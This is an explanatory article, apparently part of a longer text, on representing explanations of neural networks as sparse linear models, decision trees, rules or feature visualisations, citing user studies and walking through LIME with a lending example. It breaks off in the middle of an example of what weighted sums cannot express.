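# Choosing how to represent an explanation of a neural network: sparse linear models, decision trees, decision rules and feature visualisation

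## What an explanation of a neural network can consist of

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a decision, through a very large number of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in these calculations by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network is often accurate but nearly always hard to understand. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 62 million of these adjustable numbers. An explanation of a network is a much shorter account that a person, called the explainee, can follow.

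Four forms of explanation are common: a short list of weights, a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, and pictures of what parts of the network respond to. Researchers have tested the first three with people mostly using tabular data and small networks, while the pictures come almost entirely from image classifiers. A finding about one form in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

### Units and activations

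A network consists of layers of small processing elements called units, or neurons. The input layer receives the input and the output layer gives the prediction. Everything between them is a hidden layer. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe what a unit does: it takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms a weighted sum of them, and computes from that sum a single number, its activation. In symbols,

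activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and σ is a fixed function. A popular choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

Suppose a unit receives an applicant's income and debt, in thousands, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −4. For an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the sum is 20 − 10 − 4, so the activation is 6. If the debt rises to 20, the sum falls to −4, which the activation function turns into 0. One unit is easy to follow, but a network is difficult because the next layer combines hundreds of such numbers, and the layer after that combines the results.

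Image networks repeat the same calculation at every position in the image, and researchers call the whole set of copies a channel. Much of the work on "units" in these networks is about channels rather than individual copies.

### Behaviour and internal parts

One can explain how a network's outputs depend on its inputs without examining its hidden layers. The usual method is to record the network's outputs on many inputs and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, that reproduces them. The surrogate produces an output for any input, so one can compare its prediction with the network's, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out.

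The alternative is to look inside the network and describe a single unit by the inputs that push its activation past some threshold. Specialists in rule extraction have distinguished these two approaches since the 1990s, calling methods "pedagogical" if they treat the network as a black box and "decompositional" if they work unit by unit. The approaches suit different people. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision and has no use for a description of a single unit. An engineer who suspects that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background may well want to find the unit that responds to snow.

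Sparse linear models, decision trees and decision rules can explain either a network's output or the activation of a unit inside it. Both are numbers that depend on the input, so a surrogate can reproduce either. Feature visualisation, which produces pictures, is mainly for explaining internal parts. A researcher can also make a picture for a unit in the output layer, such as the one for "dog", but it shows only what increases that unit's activation. It gives no output for a new photograph, so it cannot replace the network as a surrogate can.

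### The four forms

Suppose a lender's network takes twenty facts about an applicant and outputs "approve" or "refuse".

A sparse linear model is a weighted sum of inputs in which most weights are zero. As a surrogate for the lender's network it might be

score = 2 × (years in present job) − 3 × (missed payments) + 1

with approval whenever the score is above zero. The other eighteen facts have a weight of zero and drop out. An applicant with four years in the job and two missed payments scores 3, which means approval. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the same form for single units, with everyday concepts in place of the inputs. Their description of one unit in an image classifier begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the estimated probability that the image contains that thing.

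A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction, at a point called a leaf. A tree for the lender could first test whether the applicant has more than two missed payments. If so, it predicts refusal. If not, it tests whether the applicant has been in the job for at least a year, and predicts approval if they have and refusal if they haven't. Trees can also describe a network's internal parts. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes an older method, CRED, which fits a tree to every unit, using the previous layer's outputs as the tree's inputs.

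A decision rule is an if-then statement whose "if" part is a conjunction, meaning several conditions joined by AND that must all hold. An example is "IF missed payments are at most two AND years in the job are at least one, THEN approve", which is one path through the tree above. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) notes that any tree can be turned into rules like this, one for each leaf.

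A rule for a unit gives the conditions under which the unit is active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes unit 483 of a scene-recognition network as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This can be split into two rules that are each a conjunction, one for water that is not blue and one for a river that is not blue. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and describes sparse autoencoder features instead of units. Such a feature is a direction in the network's activations, in effect a weighted combination of units. A second network finds these directions under the constraint that only a few are active at once. One of the features becomes active at the word "then" when "If" has come earlier in the text.

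Feature visualisation explains a unit of a network with images rather than words or formulas. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, until the image activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applies this method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For one unit, the method produced pictures of several kinds of ball, which the viewer has to identify as balls.

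### Global and local explanations, and fidelity

A global explanation covers the network's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation covers a single decision or a small region of inputs. The lender's tree is global if the lender means it to explain every decision, and local if the lender means it to explain only decisions about applicants much like the one at the desk. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a local example from medicine, in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation, which would be different for another patient, lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

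Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains on a given set of inputs. If a decision tree used as a surrogate gives the same answer as a lender's network on 930 of 1,000 loan applications, its fidelity on those applications is 93%. Accuracy instead compares answers with the truth, which here is whether borrowers repaid. A surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces the network's errors, as an explanation of the network should.

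Two surrogates for the same network can both look sensible and still conflict. An applicant with one year in the job and two missed payments scores −3 on the weighted sum above, which means refusal, but the tree approves the same applicant. The network gives only one answer, so one of the surrogates is wrong about what it does with this applicant, and a reader can't tell which from the surrogates alone.

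The definition includes "on stated inputs" because an explanation that is accurate for some inputs may be wrong for others. A straight line can follow a curve closely near one point and miss it everywhere else, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. Descriptions of units have a similar problem when researchers base them only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured the change in the network's performance on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for about 1.5% of the channel's total effect. A description based on those images could be fully accurate for them and still leave most of the channel's effect unexplained.

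### Two tests of understanding

An explanation can have high fidelity without the explainee understanding it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests of people's understanding. In forward simulation, the explainee receives an explanation and an input and predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the explainee changes an input so that the network's output changes.

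For the applicant with four years in the job and two missed payments, forward simulation with the weighted sum means working out the score of 3 and answering "approve". Counterfactual simulation means finding a change that brings the score down to zero, which one more missed payment does. With the tree, the explainee finds the same change without arithmetic by looking for a threshold to cross. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave people both tests, using weights and trees as global surrogates for a small network with six inputs, and let them change only one input in the counterfactual test. For a description of a unit, the equivalent of forward simulation is predicting the unit's activation on a new input.

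Recent papers may use these terms differently, so it helps to check which test a term refers to. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" for predicting a model's answer to a changed question, which is forward simulation on an altered input under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions.

### Measuring size

Three of the four forms have customary measures of size.

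| Form | Usual measure of size | Size of the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | Number of non-zero weights | 2 |
| Decision tree | Depth (longest series of tests) and number of leaves | Depth 2, 3 leaves |
| Decision rules | Number of rules and conditions per rule | 1 rule, 2 conditions |
| Feature visualisation | None agreed | – |

Methods often limit the size of an explanation from the start. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give "decision trees of depth 3" as an example of a class of interpretable models, and Ribeiro and colleagues let the user set the maximum number of non-zero weights. Mu and Andreas limit the number of concepts in a formula that describes a unit, as does *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). When Mu and Andreas raised that limit from one concept to ten, their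 formulas matched the units better, but still not very closely. The average overlap, measured as the area where the formula holds and the unit is active divided by the area where at least one of these is true, rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

These measures are cruder than they look. A tree of depth 6 can have anything from 7 to 64 leaves, so depth alone is a poor guide to its size. When a reader works through a list of rules in order, the total number of conditions overstates the effort for any one case. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions a reader has to check may be a more accurate measure. The measures also can't be converted into one another. The lender's tree and the lender's rule make exactly the same decisions (if the rule refuses everyone it does not cover), yet the tree counts as three leaves and the rule as one rule. Nobody has shown that five weights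 take a reader the same effort as five rules. Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it demands, but concede that the formulas in the literature measure only its size.

The size of an explanation is even harder to measure when it consists of pictures. Counting the images is unreliable because one image can show a great deal or very little, and the researcher decides how many to make. Olah and colleagues found that a single picture may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. When they generated several pictures that differed from one another, the pictures showed that one GoogLeNet unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The explanation of that unit could be counted as one item or three. For a whole network, the count soon stops being useful. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* estimates that displaying every channel in GoogLeNet,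 with pictures for high and low activation and eight training images for each, would take more than 50,000 images.

### Form, size and explainee

Anyone preparing an explanation has to choose its form and maximum size to suit a particular explainee. Much of the literature before 2017 passed over this choice. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then compete to build better models within that class, on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether all the models in such a class are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few typical examples.

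"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes starting with the basic units of an explanation, which it calls cognitive chunks. In psychology, a chunk is a group of details that a person handles as one item. Explanations can differ in the form of their chunks and in how many they contain. These two properties may interact, because a typical example carries far more information than a single feature, so people may not be able to handle as many examples as features.

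What counts as one chunk also depends on the reader. "Neurological disorder" is a single item to a clinician but may be a long list of separate diseases to somebody else. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore expected that experts in a field might prefer a somewhat larger explanation, one that confirms what they know, over a small and opaque one. A year earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly guessed that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed their ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments with people, and Lage and colleagues soon varied the number of chunks directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

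## Deciding what the explainee must do with the explanation

The first step in choosing a form of explanation is to decide what the explainee will do with it, because a form that works for one task can fail at another. In an experiment with wine data, people using a decision tree predicted three-quarters of a network's outputs correctly, but the same group succeeded in only about a quarter of their attempts to change an output.

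Four tasks cover most cases, and all of them could come up at the lender. A loan officer may need to predict what the network will decide about an applicant. A rejected applicant wants to find a change that would get the loan approved. The officer may also have to notice and overrule a wrong decision by the network. An engineer who maintains the network may want to learn how one of its units works.

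Predicting the network's outputs and noticing wrong ones require almost opposite habits. To predict an output, the officer has to follow the network's calculation even where it goes wrong. To notice a wrong output, the officer has to compare it with something else, such as a fact about the applicant that the network never received. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) lists similar tasks for a survey on trees, and adds checking whether a general statement, such as "nobody with three missed payments gets a loan", agrees with the model.

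### Predicting an output and changing it

For their comparison of weights and trees as surrogates, Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained one small network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and another to tell high-quality wines from low-quality ones, using attributes such as a mushroom's height or a wine's alcohol content. (Their paper calls the trees "Rules".)

The 340 participants were recruited online. One group saw weights and another saw a tree. A third, "hybrid" group saw either weights or a tree on each trial, chosen at random. The weight explanations showed three or six weights, and the trees had a depth of 2 or 3.

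The researchers picked the cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them, so a higher score with one form of explanation can't come from a more faithful surrogate on those cases. They also balanced the two possible outputs so that guessing would score 50%. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some without, and learned the network's answer after each one. Participants then made 40 attempts to change an output by altering a single attribute.

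When people could see the explanation, they correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs on mushrooms with the tree and 65.6% with weights. When they had to work from memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Accuracy with weights stayed about the same, so weights did better than the tree on wine from memory, at 72.3%.

Changing an output was much harder than predicting one. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with a tree. On mushrooms, the forms of explanation did not differ significantly. The size of the explanation made no significant difference on either task, though trees of depth 2 and depth 3 are not very different.

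Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree probably led on mushrooms because it had two fewer leaves than the wine tree and because the mushroom attributes were less linearly related to the output. In a linear model, increasing an attribute always pushes the output in the same direction, whereas a tree can test an attribute twice and treat middling values differently from extreme ones. The second reason is a little puzzling, since both surrogates agreed with the network equally often on the cases that people saw. People who are thinking in weights may find it harder to learn a non-linear pattern from feedback, but the experiment did not test that.

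These results describe people who could already read the explanations. Another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, failed a short comprehension check and did not take part. A lender that sends a tree or a list of weights to all its rejected applicants has no such filter and should expect lower scores.

### Why trees are easier to read than to recall

To find out how people use the two forms, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while they worked. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, multiplying each value by its weight, dropping the small terms, and checking whether the total was above or below zero. This failed when the total was close to zero, and one student said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". Others ignored the numbers. They remembered which attributes pushed towards which answer and looked at whether those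 attributes were high or low.

With a tree, the students started at the top and followed the branches. This is quick when the tree is on the screen. When they worked from memory, they had to recall each attribute and its threshold in turn. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold for that test was 0.72.

The researchers turned these strategies into a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM. In the model, memory holds small items, and the reader recalls an item only if its strength exceeds a threshold. Apart from random noise, the strength is

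strength = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) − mismatches

where each t is the time since one earlier use of the item, and "mismatches" counts the ways in which the item differs from what the reader is looking for. Frequent and recent use therefore makes an item easier to recall. If a reader has looked at a weight four times, each time about 100 seconds ago, its strength is ln(4 × 0.1), or about −0.9. A single look at the same distance gives ln(0.1), or about −2.3.

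In this model, a weight is one item, and the attribute's name is enough to retrieve it. Each test in a tree is three items: the attribute, the threshold, and which branch leads where. Reaching a leaf through two tests therefore takes seven recalls, counting the prediction at the end, while a sum with three weights takes three. A reader who forgets one weight can still use the others, but forgetting a tree's first test leaves no way to reach a prediction. Forgetting matters even less when the reader judges by eye, because this requires only the direction and rough importance of each attribute, and feedback keeps correcting these.

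CoXAM chooses among strategies by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time it takes:

value = probability of being right − γ × time

where γ is how much the reader minds spending time. After fitting the model to each participant's answers, the researchers could estimate how well each strategy worked. On wine, judging by eye was right 73.3% of the time and rough arithmetic only 48.1%. On mushrooms the arithmetic did better, by 62.7% to 52.8%, probably because the weights there were smaller and the sums easier. These figures describe simulated readers. In the large experiment nobody observed which strategy a participant was using. The simulated scores for prediction were nevertheless close to the real ones, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points and a correlation of 0.91 across conditions.

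Offering both forms also calls for caution, because people may simply use the faster one. In the model's hybrid condition, simulated readers mostly used the tree, which took them 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for the weights. They did so even on the wine data, where judging by eye from the weights was slightly more accurate.

### Why a visible threshold does not guarantee a successful change

A tree seems ideal for finding a change, since it shows the thresholds to cross. Some students always changed the attribute at the top of the tree, and others changed the one in the last test before the leaf. With weights, the careful method was to work out how far the total was from zero and divide by a weight. One student had to bring a total of 290 below zero, and the weight for height was 90. The student worked out that 290 divided by 90 is a little over 3 and suggested reducing the height by 4.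 Many students with either form took a shortcut by repeating an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

The poor results with trees on wine seem to come partly from that shortcut, which the model assigns to about 43% of the tree group's trials. The surrogate is also part of the problem, because a tree can agree with the network on 90% of cases and still misplace the point where the output flips. If the tree puts a threshold at 11% alcohol but the network's output changes only at 11.8%, someone who moves a wine from 10.5% to 11.1% has read the tree correctly and still fails. People with trees made more cautious changes than people with weights, and in the simulations bigger changes succeeded more often.

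CoXAM matches the real scores less well on this task, with a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, so this account is more tentative than the one about memory. Even if the account is wrong, anyone who suggests a change to an applicant should first run the changed application through the network itself, because the applicant may spend a year paying off a debt to make that change.

### Exact calculation, and the layout of rules

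The tree's advantage is larger when people have to calculate exactly. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people three kinds of model to work through by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. People worked with the models themselves rather than surrogates, so fidelity was not an issue. The data had two to five inputs and were artificial, so that nobody could use prior knowledge.

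Participants first worked out the model's output for one input. Then they saw the same input with one value slightly changed and predicted the new output. Slack and colleagues call this second task "what if" explainability. The researchers supplied the change, so the task differs from finding one. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried properly.

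| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet of multiplications and additions, ending with a formula that they could paste into a search engine. For the tree, they only had to make comparisons. This experiment therefore measures how hard it is to calculate a weighted sum precisely, whereas participants in the wine and mushroom experiment could estimate. Its results support using a tree when the explainee must get individual cases exactly right and can look at the explanation while doing so.

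People predicted the neural network's output almost as well as the regression's, and the difference was not significant, even though few would call a network interpretable. They were following a worksheet, and when the input changed and they had only their earlier calculations to look at, their answers were no better than chance. A correct prediction may therefore show only that someone has carried out the steps, not that they know what the inputs do.

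Slack and colleagues also tested a measure of size that applies to every form, the number of elementary operations between input and output. In their example tree, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten tests takes 32. This measure could be used to compare a tree directly with a list of weights, which counts of leaves and weights do not allow. People took longer as the number of operations rose for all three models, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Their accuracy fell clearly only for trees, so the measure is a better guide to how long people take than to how often they make mistakes.

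Neither experiment tested rules written as separate if-then statements. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared such rules with binary trees, decision tables and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. A decision table lists each combination of conditions with its outcome. The lender's table would have one column for more than two missed payments, one for at most two and less than a year in the job, and one for at most two and a year or more in the job, with the decision at the foot of each.

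Participants answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with any other form, and most found tables easiest to use. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were inexperienced users who found logical questions about a model considerably harder than classifying a new case. The results gave only limited support to the idea that each form would suit a particular kind of task. This is some evidence against choosing a form based mainly on the task, although the comparison did not include ordinary weighted sums, where the later experiments found the sharpest reversals.

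Not everyone agrees about tables. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a visual tool for reading rule lists, notes that other studies reached different conclusions and that earlier experiments had always shown rules as plain text. Piltaver and colleagues describe one survey that judged trees more comprehensible than rules. Since a tree, a table and a set of rules can all express the same decisions, much of the difference between them must come from how they look on the page. Someone who has already fitted a tree can turn it into a table without losing fidelity, so it may be worth trying both.

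### Noticing a wrong output

In three of the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021), people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes than people who could not. The researchers, who tested 3,800 people across the four experiments, had expected the opposite.

The participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a "clear" model that showed its weights, and others saw a black box that gave only its predictions. Everyone could see all eight features, and the researchers arranged for the models to predict the same prices, so the conditions differed in presentation.

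In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. With two visible weights, the average error in guessing the prediction was $132,000, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average. When the weights were hidden, the error was $206,000 with two features and $239,000 with eight. With eight visible weights it was $261,000, the largest of the four errors. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output only when there were very few of them.

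The last two apartments in the series were unusual. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People with a clear model stayed closer to this price than people with a black box. They also made less accurate estimates for the other apartment, which had a real sale price. People with no model did best on that apartment, although the model had helped with ordinary ones.

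The difference appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in the third, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that the apartment was unusual. Participants who saw no warning estimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the black box. Among those who saw the warning, the average was $1.27 million with either model.

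The warning is easy to add, and the lender could use a similar one for applicants who are unlike most of those in the training data. It could also ask the officer for a judgement before showing the network's decision. But these experiments don't show which form is best for catching errors, because every clear model was a set of weights. They also tested lay people on house prices, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms anyway.

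In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) did compare forms of explanation, using a driving simulator. Thirty people directed a car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree, or a map that highlighted parts of the scene. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a clue that participants had learned to look for, such as a mention of the weather. The evidence of an error was therefore in the explanation, whereas in the apartment study it was in the case itself.

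People preferred sentences to maps, and maps to trees. They also accepted wrong suggestions less often with sentences than with maps. Trees took the longest to read, but participants made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with sentences or maps. Silva and colleagues think that a tree makes it easier for people to see why their last decision was wrong and correct their idea of how the assistant works. If so, a tree would suit someone learning a system over many decisions, while a sentence would suit someone who needs a quick answer. However, the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and a tree fitted to a real network might be less tidy.

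The form of explanation participants preferred was not the one they performed best with. In a follow-up with 60 people, an assistant that chose explanations by preference alone led people to accept more wrong suggestions than one that also considered their performance. Asking explainees which form they prefer is easy, but it can't replace watching them do the task.

### Learning how a unit works

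All of these experiments concern a model's final output, and none asked people to work out what a hidden unit does. The results on prediction might carry over to a tree or a few weights that describe a unit, but the wine data has named inputs with exact values, and a photograph has neither. Someone using the rule "water that is not blue" must first decide whether the picture shows water. Bin Rawshan and colleagues make the same point about explanations of images in general, and their model covers only the reasoning after this step.

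An engineer studying a unit often starts with no idea which inputs matter. The engineer can get a first guess from feature visualisation pictures, then use a rule or a short list of weights to turn that guess into predictions about new images. This order seems sensible, though that is a judgement rather than a finding.

### From task to form

The table gives a starting point for each task. In the last column, "yes" means that more than one experiment supports the entry, "partly" means that only one does, and "no" means that the entry is a judgement.

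| Task | What to try first | Does it rest on evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output with the explanation in view | A small decision tree | Yes: Bin Rawshan and colleagues on mushrooms, Slack and colleagues on artificial data |
| Predict an output from memory | A sparse linear model | Partly: Bin Rawshan and colleagues, on wine |
| Find a change that alters the output | A sparse linear model, checking the change on the network | Partly: Bin Rawshan and colleagues, on wine but not on mushrooms; the check is a judgement |
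| Answer questions about a set of rules | A decision table | Partly: Huysmans and colleagues, with inexperienced users |
| Notice a wrong output | Any form, with a warning when the input is unusual | Partly: Goldstein and colleagues for the warning, with weights only; no for the choice of form |
| Avoid repeating a mistake about the system | A decision tree | Partly: Silva and colleagues, with 30 people and hand-made trees |
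| Learn how a unit works | Feature visualisation, then a rule or a few weights | No |

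## Building a sparse linear explanation

A short list of weights is the form to try first when the explainee will predict outputs from memory or look for a change. For the lender's network, one can build it in five steps:

1. Choose inputs that the explainee can read.
2. Run the network on many applications and record its outputs. The network's probability of approval is more useful here than the final "approve" or "refuse", because it separates a narrow refusal from a clear one.
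3. Put the inputs on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread.
4. Find the weights that best reproduce the recorded outputs, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values (their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs).
5. Raise the penalty until only the wanted number of weights remains.

An explanation can use different inputs from the network it explains. A text classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers, but Ribeiro and colleagues explain its predictions by the presence or absence of whole words. For images, they use patches of similar pixels. This choice limits what the explanation can express. If a network labels every sepia photograph "retro", a list of patches can't show that the sepia tone is the reason, because every patch has it.

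### How the penalty removes weights

The last two steps use the lasso, a method from Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). For the lender's twenty facts, the lasso finds the weights and the constant that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − gᵢ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀|)

where gᵢ = b + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w₂₀xᵢ₂₀. Here N is the number of applications, xᵢ is the i-th application, and xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on are the facts in it. The network's output for that application is f(xᵢ), and the surrogate's output is gᵢ. The w's are the weights, b is the constant, Σᵢ means a sum over all the applications, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first part of the formula grows as the surrogate departs from the network, and the second grows with the weights.

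When the inputs are on a common scale and uncorrelated, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. Suppose three weights would be 2.4, −1.5 and 0.3 without a penalty. With λ = 0.5 they become 1.9, −1.0 and 0, and with λ = 1.6 only the first is left, at 0.8. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would shrink all three by the same proportion and remove none.

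The penalty that removes the third input also makes the other two weights too small. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the lasso only to choose the inputs, and then refit their weights without a penalty. In the example, this restores the weights to 2.4 and −1.5. The surrogate's fidelity is best measured on applications not used in the fitting.

To explain a unit, one records its activation in step 2 instead of the network's output. The rest of the procedure is the same.

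### Fitting the weights around one case

The best-known local version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. To explain the classification of one document, LIME deletes random words from it many times over and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a sparse linear model to the results, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original. The importance of a copy z of the document x is

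π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the two and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. LIME minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, with a limit on the number of non-zero weights.

Such a list can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy, but for one message the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

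Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers simple enough that the words they used were known. The classifiers used at most ten words from any one review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the inputs a classifier uses when there are few of them, though it doesn't show that the weights are the right size.

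LIME works differently on tables of numbers. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default settings. LIME divides the range of each input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It then creates 5,000 artificial cases by picking a random bin for each input and a value within that bin. The surrogate's inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether an artificial applicant's debt is in the same bin as the real applicant's. Each weight therefore applies to a statement like "debt is between 8,000 and 15,000". It doesn't show how much the prediction changes with each extra thousand of debt, so the explainee can't use it to work out how much debt to pay off.

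### What the width of the neighbourhood changes

In the tabular version, the importance of an artificial applicant is exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of inputs in a different bin from the real applicant's and ν is the width. With twenty inputs and four bins each, an artificial applicant differs on 15 inputs on average. At a width of 1, such an applicant counts for 0.06% as much as one who matches on every input. At a width of 4, which is close to the default for twenty inputs, the figure is 63%, so the default explanation is much less local than its name suggests.

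A neighbourhood can be too narrow. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained one prediction about a wine at three widths. At 0.1 every weight was zero, because the fit counted almost nothing but the wine itself, and a constant is enough to fit a single point. The order of the inputs also differed between widths of 0.75 and 100. The researchers propose drawing the artificial cases close to the real one, instead of drawing them widely and then discounting most of them. With this method, the weights for a smooth model approach the slope of its output at that point as the neighbourhood narrows. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly deleted.

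Garreau and von Luxburg proved that all the weights approach zero as the width does, and that at very large widths the distance weighting has no effect. At widths in between, a weight can change sign, so the same fact can count for the applicant at one width and against them at another. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths, and they consider the default satisfactory. The number of bins can matter just as much. In one of their tests, the model to be explained was itself a weighted sum, and changing from four bins to five brought every weight in the explanation close to zero. This happened because LIME in effect compares the average value in the case's own bin with the average in the others, and the case lay in the middle of each feature's range, where with five bins the two averages were the same.

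According to *OptiLIME* (2020), wider neighbourhoods give more stable weights but a worse local fit. There is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data, according to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024). *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of width on 1,000 German credit records, which have twenty inputs like the lender's, and found that a slight change could alter the weights considerably. The model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), as it was for Gaudel's wine. A forest's output moves in steps, so a smooth network may be less sensitive to width, but Garreau and von Luxburg saw weights change sign with a smooth model too. A sensible precaution is to fit the explanation at several widths and leave out any input whose weight changes sign.

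### One prediction by hand

Suppose the lender fits a surrogate with three weights, converts them back to ordinary units, and gets

score = 2 × (years in present job) − 3 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (debt in thousands) + 4

with approval whenever the score is above zero. An applicant has been in the job for three years, has missed two payments and owes 12,000. The score is 6 − 6 − 6 + 4 = −2, which means refusal.

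As in the mushroom example, dividing the shortfall of 2 by the size of a weight shows how far that input has to move.

| Input | Value | Contribution to the score | Single change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in present job | 3 | +6 | Just over 1 more year |
| Missed payments | 2 | −6 | 1 fewer |
| Debt in thousands | 12 | −6 | Just over 4 less |

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one compares a year with a thousand of debt. One way is to divide each change by the input's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 5 years, 1 missed payment and 8,000 of debt, the changes come to about 0.2, 1 and 0.5, so the extra year is the smallest. It may not be the easiest, because although the applicant can't undo a missed payment, they might be able to pay off 4,000 well before the year is up.

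### What a weighted sum can and cannot state

A weighted sum describes gradual influence well. In the formula above, each additional thousand of debt lowers the score by the same amount, and a strength can offset a weakness, so one more year in the job makes up for 4,000 of debt. A decision tree would need a long series of thresholds to approximate this trade-off.

The form can't state that one input matters only when another is present. Suppose the lender's network gives a risk of 1 to applicants who have both a large debt and an unstable job, and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum is

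risk = 0.5 × (large debt) + 0.5 × (unstable job) − 0.25

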